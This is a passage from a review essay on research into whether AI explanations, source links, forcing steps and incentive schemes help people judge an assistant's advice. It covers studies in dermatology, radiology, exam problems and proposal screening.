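The loan officers were deciding about other people, and the explanation could make them feel guilty. Someone asking an assistant about their own savings has no borrower to treat unfairly and may be more willing to look at the explanation. The second result may apply more widely, because people who ask for advice often know things that the assistant doesn't. An explanation can show them whether the assistant has overlooked or misread something they know, but they may not think to ask for it.

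### When opacity lowers trust

Opacity is most likely to lower trust when something draws users' attention to what they can't see, for example when they catch an error or learn that advertisers influence the answers. Surprising advice also draws attention to opacity, but it can lead people to look for reasons to agree. When an assistant gives a fluent answer that the user can't judge, nothing may prompt them to think about opacity. This account is based on studies of different systems and tasks, none of which varied how much people could see of how an assistant reached its advice.

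None of these studies followed the same people for months. The experiments covered a handful of questions each, and Ryser and colleagues asked people to remember how their trust had changed. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) compares its results in 17 countries with those of a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, but the researchers questioned different people each time. Average trust in a country could therefore stay level while frequent users became more trusting and everyone else became less so.

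A study that followed individuals could also show whether trust grows because an assistant gives good advice or because its mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers would need to record the advice people received, whether they followed it, and how things turned out. They could give half the participants, chosen at random, more information about how the assistant produced its advice. For choices such as changing jobs, the outcome might take years to appear.

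## What explanations do to trust and accuracy

Many people who worry about opaque advice propose having the assistant explain itself. Researchers can test this by giving people the same kind of advice with and without reasons and counting how often they reach the right answer. This doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful, because people could still decide well after an unfaithful explanation or be misled by a faithful one.

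An explanation can make people follow advice more often without making them better at judging it. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user follows 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. The user then follows 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If explanations raise the rate to 90%, the user follows 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The user is probably better off overall, but no better at spotting mistakes. If the assistant were right on only 20 of the questions, the same explanations would add 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones. An explanation that improved the user's judgment would make them follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

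### More agreement with right and wrong advice

A study of skin cancer shows how explanations can increase agreement with both correct and incorrect advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The researchers showed photographs of moles to 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether 12 moles were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless, once with help from AI and once without. The AI was an image classifier, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two.

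Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows by how many percentage points each display raised or lowered people's accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
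| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, explanations raise average accuracy when 4.8a is greater than 6.5(1 − a), or when a is above about 58%. This assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate model. The model tested was right 83% of the time, so people did slightly better with explanations on average, although the overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

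An average like this gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, and most of the improvement with AI came from people recognizing harmless moles more often. With the AI's help, people were right 75.8% of the time, but they would have been right 83.3% of the time if they had always copied its answer.

The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that had to justify predictions made by a separate classifier. The explanations therefore could not show how the classifier reached its predictions, and they supported wrong predictions as well as right ones. In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a warning sign of melanoma. The explanations rarely described features that were absent, but they often cited warning signs that were only partly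 present or hard to see.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from low-quality written explanations than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. Someone without medical knowledge could hardly tell a poor explanation from a good one. Xu and colleagues say their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. An assistant explaining its own advice might do better than GPT-4V, but it can also write a justification after choosing its answer.

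### False trust

Another way to judge an explanation is to ask how many of the answers that people accept are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

In one study, high school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

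The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments afterwards.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust |
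|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper's introduction states that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in the results, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people in that group would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People shown one-sided explanations would accept more wrong answers (58) but also more right ones (74), so 44% of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

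Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. That is plausible, but people who know little about a subject are also the most likely to want an explanation. The figures support a narrower worry about one-sided explanations, the only display that led people to reject a smaller share of wrong answers.

People who saw arguments for and against an answer rejected the most wrong answers, but they were only as accurate as people who saw reasoning traces. People who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the researchers present two-sided arguments as the only display that improved judgment. The choice between traces and two-sided arguments depends on whether it is worse to reject a right answer, which people did less often with traces, or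 to accept a wrong one, which they did less often with two-sided arguments.

The groups are also too small for a confident ranking of the displays. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If those judgments were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about seven percentage points between two groups, which is the gap between the answer-only group and the group that saw both sides. This experiment therefore cannot show that two-sided arguments work, though they are worth testing on more people.

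### Reasons for a judgment call

The quality of a proposal, unlike the answer to an exam problem, is partly a matter of opinion. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real proposals on health equity should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

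The conclusion changed as the researchers revised the paper. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reported that evaluators made better decisions with AI advice, explained or not, than without it, and that explanations did not improve decisions further. In the newest version, as described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations without explanations improved decisions but explained ones did not. All the versions report that explanations made evaluators follow the advice more, at least on some kinds of criteria.

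People can follow advice more often without making better decisions. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the first draft, called explained advice "particularly effective" and noted that evaluators were more likely to follow it. The later analysis compared the evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's and found no such benefit.

The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject a proposal. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's account of the newest version, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% for evaluators who never saw its advice. Explanations made evaluators follow more of the AI's recommendations to reject, so they advanced fewer proposals that the panel of four experts would have rejected, but also rejected substantially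 more that the panel would have advanced.

In effect, explanations made the evaluators stricter. A funder might want strict evaluators if one bad project could ruin it. But strictness is a poor fit for a first round, because a rejected proposal gets no second look, while later rounds can still remove a weak one. The panel's opinion is also only a proxy for what matters, which is whether a proposal would have improved anyone's health.

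The first draft suggests that evaluators treated factual reasons differently from opinions. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed its advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with an explanation. On objective criteria, explanations made no significant difference. Evaluators can check a factual reason against the application, which they can't do with a claim that a proposal lacks promise.

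Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more overruled it more often, especially when it gave reasons. The researchers took this as a sign of scrutiny, but these evaluators may have clicked more because they already had doubts. Wright reports that the newest version of the paper emphasizes a different conclusion, that explanations suppressed "productive overrides," in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, because people read the reasons instead of checking for themselves. Both effects could occur in the same experiment if people check reasons about facts but accept reasons about quality.

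### Doctors and radiologists

Specialists should find it easier than lay people to catch a bad explanation. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. The bare prediction raised the accuracy of their first choice the most, by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it the least, by 17.7 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

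Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their medical knowledge. According to the lead author, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

This account is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose, since their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only on cases people would otherwise have gotten right, so a 21-point fall like the lay people's was hardly possible. A physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another would also look just as resistant as one who ignored the AI.

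A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential," defined as giving right answers only when the AI was right. But this definition also covers people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer, so it may partly measure lack of knowledge.

The one benefit of written explanations for the physicians was a closer match between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Doctors who are less confident when they are wrong know better when to order another test, even if their first diagnoses are no more accurate.

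The most favorable result for explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each case had a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI. Others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or its single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table's last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

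| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis with little or no explanation, but the advice itself also differed. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 out of 20. That is an increase of five percentage points, so better advice could explain much of the difference.

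Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage over the diagnosis alone (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between step-by-step reasoning (94.0%) and little or no explanation (89.6%). They point out that this check also removes the cases where AI support mattered most. The advantage fell just short of significance (P = 0.081) in another check that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. The steps probably helped somewhat, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because each of these two groups had only 23 or 24 people.

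Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often with and without the steps, which gives little support to the researchers' view that the steps helped them recognize GPT-4's mistakes. The main difference appeared when GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists then followed the step-by-step advice 94.0% of the time and the briefer advice 81.2% of the time. The steps seem to have helped by making radiologists accept more correct diagnoses, even poorly argued ones. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so they could improve by following it more often.

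The results for the list of five diagnoses also show that offering alternatives is different from offering arguments against an answer. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first choice 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful.

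### Whether readers notice bad reasoning

An explanation can protect people from bad advice only if they notice when its reasoning is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one picture and a description of a situation, with a model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable and its step-by-step reasons. Some explanations were sound, but the researchers had altered others to leave out an important step, contradict themselves, or mention something that was not in the picture or the description.

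The researchers then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Each person rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

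Readers noticed most contradictions and invented details, but only about four in ten reported a missing step. Even that figure may be too high, since about 15% reported an error when there was none. Readers who missed an error of any kind trusted the system about as much as those who saw a sound explanation (3.12 compared with 3.23), while trust was only 1.99 among readers who caught the error.

A missing step is hard to notice because readers have to think of it themselves. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues examined reasoning by six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. For the $8,000 venture, an explanation could be accurate about the friend's sales and the size of the market, but the advice could still be bad if it ignored whether the investor could afford to lose the money.

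Confident wording reduced how often readers reported an error, from 50.4% of explanations with words like "might" and "perhaps" to 40.5% of those with phrases like "without doubt." Their trust and agreement hardly changed. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether flawed explanations are worse than none.

People seem to get some warning of wrong answers from reasoning they find unhelpful. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and correctly judged whether an answer was right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged correctly 66.7% of the time, because most of the answers that came with those traces were wrong.

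People rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model wrote those explanations after the answer had been produced. Companies that show users a readable summary instead of the raw trace may be removing the confusion that would have made some users suspicious.

### Trust, responsibility and being misled

Explanations might also affect reliance by changing how people see the AI and their own role. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's recommendation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

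On average, wrong advice made each person abandon a right first judgment on one car, and right advice made them correct a wrong one on 0.6 cars. People who saw the chart found the AI more transparent, and those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result.

The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to being misled. Transparency itself was associated with being misled less (an effect of −0.255 in their statistical model). But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence, which added 0.211, and with giving the AI more responsibility, which added 0.217. The three effects sum to 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent were misled slightly more often overall. They were also corrected more often, by nearly the same amount.

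The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations than it appears from these figures. The researchers randomly assigned only the chart. The links from perceived transparency onward are correlations based on a questionnaire that people answered after seeing all the cars, and those who had often followed the AI might have called it competent to justify their choices. The correlation between seeing the chart and being misled was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The study suggests how the charts could do harm but doesn't show that they did, and an LLM's prose may affect people differently from a chart.

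Responsibility still deserves attention in real advice. In the car experiment, participants lost almost no money if they made a mistake. Someone who loses $8,000 on an assistant's recommendation bears the whole loss, even if the explanation made the decision feel shared. The risk of such a loss might make people more careful than the participants were, but Matschak and colleagues did not test this.

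### Judging before seeing the advice

If people use an explanation to form their opinion, asking for their opinion before showing the explanation might help. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order for lay people and physicians. Some judged each photograph without the AI and then revised their answer with its help. Others saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

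The order made no difference to final accuracy in either group, but it may have affected how people used the advice. When the AI came first, the share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, although the difference was not significant after adjusting for their backgrounds. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the increase was 19.0 points. According to the paper's summary, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results in both groups when the suggestion was wrong.

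The researchers recommend that people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Their results support this for cases where the AI is wrong, but overall accuracy was the same either way, which suggests that early advice helped about as much when the AI was right. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence than late advice. Judging first gives people some protection from bad advice but may reduce the benefit of good advice.

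People making a personal decision have another reason to judge before consulting the assistant. An investor who writes down how much money they can afford to lose before asking about a venture has a record of their preferences that the assistant's answer has not influenced. The skin disease experiments could not test this benefit because the right diagnosis did not depend on anyone's preferences.

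### When explanations help

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its probability of being right. The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In the August 2026 revision, they report that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not quite significant (p = .055) and conclude that no kind works best everywhere.

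The accuracy of the advice explains some of the disagreement. Explanations often make people agree with advice more often, which raises average accuracy if the advice is usually right, as it was for the moles and the scans. Explanations should therefore look better, on average, with today's stronger assistants than with the older models in these experiments. But the remaining mistakes might be harder to catch, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. Accuracy cannot explain the result for the proposals, where GPT-4's recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations.

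Being able to check the reasons may explain that difference. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, but an evaluator cannot look up whether a proposal is promising. In the exam experiment, people who said they knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were right 47.4% of the time with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against. But people who had no idea how to solve it also did better with a reasoning trace (58.9%) than with the answer alone (46.7%), so an explanation may help even people who cannot check it properly. These subgroups are small, and the differences may not hold up in a larger study.

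Expertise probably matters mainly because it lets people check the AI's advice. This would explain why the experts who screened proposals followed explanations as much as everyone else. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and such experience does not provide a correct answer to check against when the judgement is a matter of opinion. Workload may matter too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), an abstract of the proposal study, links reliance on explanations to the high mental load of rapid screening. The radiologists, by contrast, had no time limit. No one compared rushed and unhurried evaluators in the same experiment, so the role of workload is still a guess.

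These accounts of expertise, checking and workload are all inferences from comparing experiments that differ at once in the people, the task, the model and the kind of explanation. A better test would give the same advice to experts and lay people, with and without time pressure, and vary how often the advice was right and whether participants could check the reasons.

Such a test should also include information that only the user has, because in most of these experiments people saw roughly the same evidence as the AI. In Chan's loan experiment, described earlier, participants knew why a borrower had been out of work and the AI did not, and *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that explanations made their decisions more accurate.

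## Ways to make people check an assistant's advice

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the reader examines it, and many readers don't. Some researchers have therefore kept the advice the same but required people to do something before accepting it, such as answering the question themselves. A procedure like this works if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Experiments that include only wrong advice can't test this, because a procedure that made people distrust all advice would look like a success.

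### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. In medicine, it may be a checklist or a "time-out" before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested swaps with reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice at once. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise.

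When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing versions picked its suggested ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice at once. People without any AI picked it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

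Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to how often people found the right ingredient (57% compared with 56%). The AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected some correct advice along with the wrong advice. This is consistent with the skin disease experiments described earlier, in which judging before seeing the advice did not change overall accuracy.

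People rated the forcing versions as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who rated the system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might pick one that protects people less. On a stricter measure that required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, the forcing versions clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking when the AI was wrong.

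### Rejecting right advice too

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a similar test with a language model. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left out so they had to work it out from the argument. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

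| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

All three changes made people reject more wrong advice. Leaving out the answer and highlighting also seem to have made them reject more right advice, although those differences were not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed.

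None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy. Following correct advice always produces a correct answer, but rejecting wrong advice produces one only if the person's own answer was correct, and only 36% of first answers were. People also gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

The reminder is free and takes almost no time, but it had no clear benefit on the jar questions. Each person also saw it on only a few questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

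Leaving out the answer there made people much less likely to move toward helpful advice (67% of the time, down from 91%), but more likely to resist unhelpful advice (43%, up from 15%). If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the 24-point loss on helpful advice would outweigh the 28-point gain on unhelpful advice unless more than about 46% of the advice was unhelpful, and few people would keep using an assistant that bad.

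### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources have worked better, because they give people new evidence as well as a reason to pause. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the assistant's.

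| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whether or not there was an explanation. People still accepted most of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

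Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people click more. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. This is a risk with real assistants, which sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. The experiment used real and relevant links, so it doesn't show how people would respond to fake or irrelevant ones.

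People were also more careful when an explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, the assistant said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so something else about those questions may have caused the difference. No explanation for a right answer contained one, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions also make people reject good advice.

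A user can look for contradictions by asking the same question in several new chats. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that participants took inconsistent answers as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable. But consistent answers don't show that the assistant is right.

### Verification buttons and a friendly style

Since many people never open a link, a designer might require them to check an assistant's advice. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

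*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study that varied how conversational an assistant was and how people could check its advice. One group had no way to check, a second saw a small warning icon, a third had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could click the button if they wished.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The warning icon alone did not help, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with, which would exaggerate its benefit. Because everyone received false information, the experiment also cannot show whether the buttons would help people recognize true answers or just make them suspicious.

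In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly found that people agreed with more wrong answers when a chatbot's style was warm. They also found that checking depended on the person, as some users always checked facts and others never did. Optional tools may therefore mainly help people who would have checked anyway.

### Inspecting reasoning steps and plans

A long argument is harder to check than a single fact. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that searches a model's reasoning trace for errors. It splits the trace into sentences, identifies which sentences each conclusion depends on, looks up factual claims online, and uses a logic program to test whether the conclusions follow. The user sees a diagram with the suspicious steps marked.

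Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the Hubble Space Telescope's launch and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts to get 33. The subtraction is correct, but the telescope launched in 1990, so the answer should be 35. ReasonDiag can flag the date and show that the final answer depends on it.

The 16 people the researchers interviewed found the tool helpful for understanding traces and locating errors. The study did not test whether they accepted wrong advice less often or right advice more often. The tool also marks a claim as an error when it finds no evidence for or against it, which could make people doubt sound reasoning. It needs the full trace, which the companies behind the most popular assistants don't provide.

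People can also check an assistant's plan. Some agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks, show their plan before acting. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 in six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both, and some did neither.

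Editing helped with one flawed plan. The agent had put two currency exchanges into a single step, so it carried out only one. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of people who could edit it did. On the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing made the plan worse on average. When people did not also supervise the actions, editing a plan for setting alarms lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

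Approving each of the agent's actions helped most with a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. The success rate for that task rose from 6% to 23%. Overall, neither approving actions nor editing plans made people better at judging when to trust the agent, and most people trusted the flawed plans. Editing plans also increased mental effort and frustration.

Asking people questions about a plan might avoid this damage, because they don't have to change anything. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, some did both, and some did neither.

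People who were asked about assumptions missed fewer errors than people who were asked "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. It is therefore doubtful that asking about assumptions helps. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

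### The cost of staying watchful

All of these procedures take effort, and checking finds errors less often as assistants improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton explains that an AI that rarely fails is expensive to supervise, because people must keep reviewing work that is almost always correct. A company may then choose not to supervise it, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

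Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an answer takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always catches any mistake. The employer pays a bonus for every answer that ends up right. A reviewer who never checks still earns the bonus whenever the assistant is right, so checking raises the chance of a bonus only by the assistant's error rate. Checking is therefore worthwhile to the reviewer only if the error rate multiplied by the bonus is at least $1.

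| Assistant's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

The employer has to pay this bonus on every right answer, including those that needed no correction. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme that bases pay only on whether the final answers are right, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. More complicated bonus schemes might slow this growth but cannot stop it.

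One solution is to plant errors. Suppose the employer replaces 5% of the assistant's answers with known mistakes, without saying which, and pays the reviewer $20 for each one corrected. The employer then pays the reviewer an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1 per answer checked, however rarely the assistant itself makes a mistake. The method fails if reviewers can recognize the planted errors without checking the other answers.

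This theory assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) ran experiments with real people to test bonuses designed to reward checking when it was most useful. The bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, reduced the number of tasks people completed, and could make people rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better. Workers may also misjudge how good the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how this affects their effort.

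### Rare decisions and routine ones

People deciding about their own money don't need to be paid to check advice, because they bear any loss themselves. But the risk of loss alone may not be enough. In the film experiments described earlier, paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it.

Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how much is at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant's advice is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches a third of those mistakes. If a mistake would lose the whole stake, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 1/3 × $8,000, or about $133, on the $8,000 venture, and 50 cents on a $30 purchase. The benefit is smaller if the check also leads the person to reject good advice.

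For a rare and costly decision, it therefore makes sense to spend an hour on checks that bring in new evidence. The investor could write down an opinion first, open the sources for the most important claims, and ask the assistant for arguments on both sides. Reading the sources has the best experimental support of these three checks. The investor should also look for evidence that the advice is right, since passing up a good investment is a mistake too.

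For routine decisions, checking everything isn't worth the effort, and people are unlikely to keep it up. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their study was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This requires confidence figures that distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and a company would still need to check a sample of the confident cases, because those figures could be wrong.

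A person who asks an assistant many small questions can check a few of the answers at random. This would miss most individual mistakes, but after a few dozen checks the person would have a rough idea of how often the assistant is wrong on questions of that kind.

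## Trust based on track record, testing and disclosure

A user who spot-checks an assistant learns roughly how often it is wrong without learning why. Some philosophers argue that a good enough track record justifies trust, even if nobody understands how the assistant produces its advice.

### Whether a good record is enough

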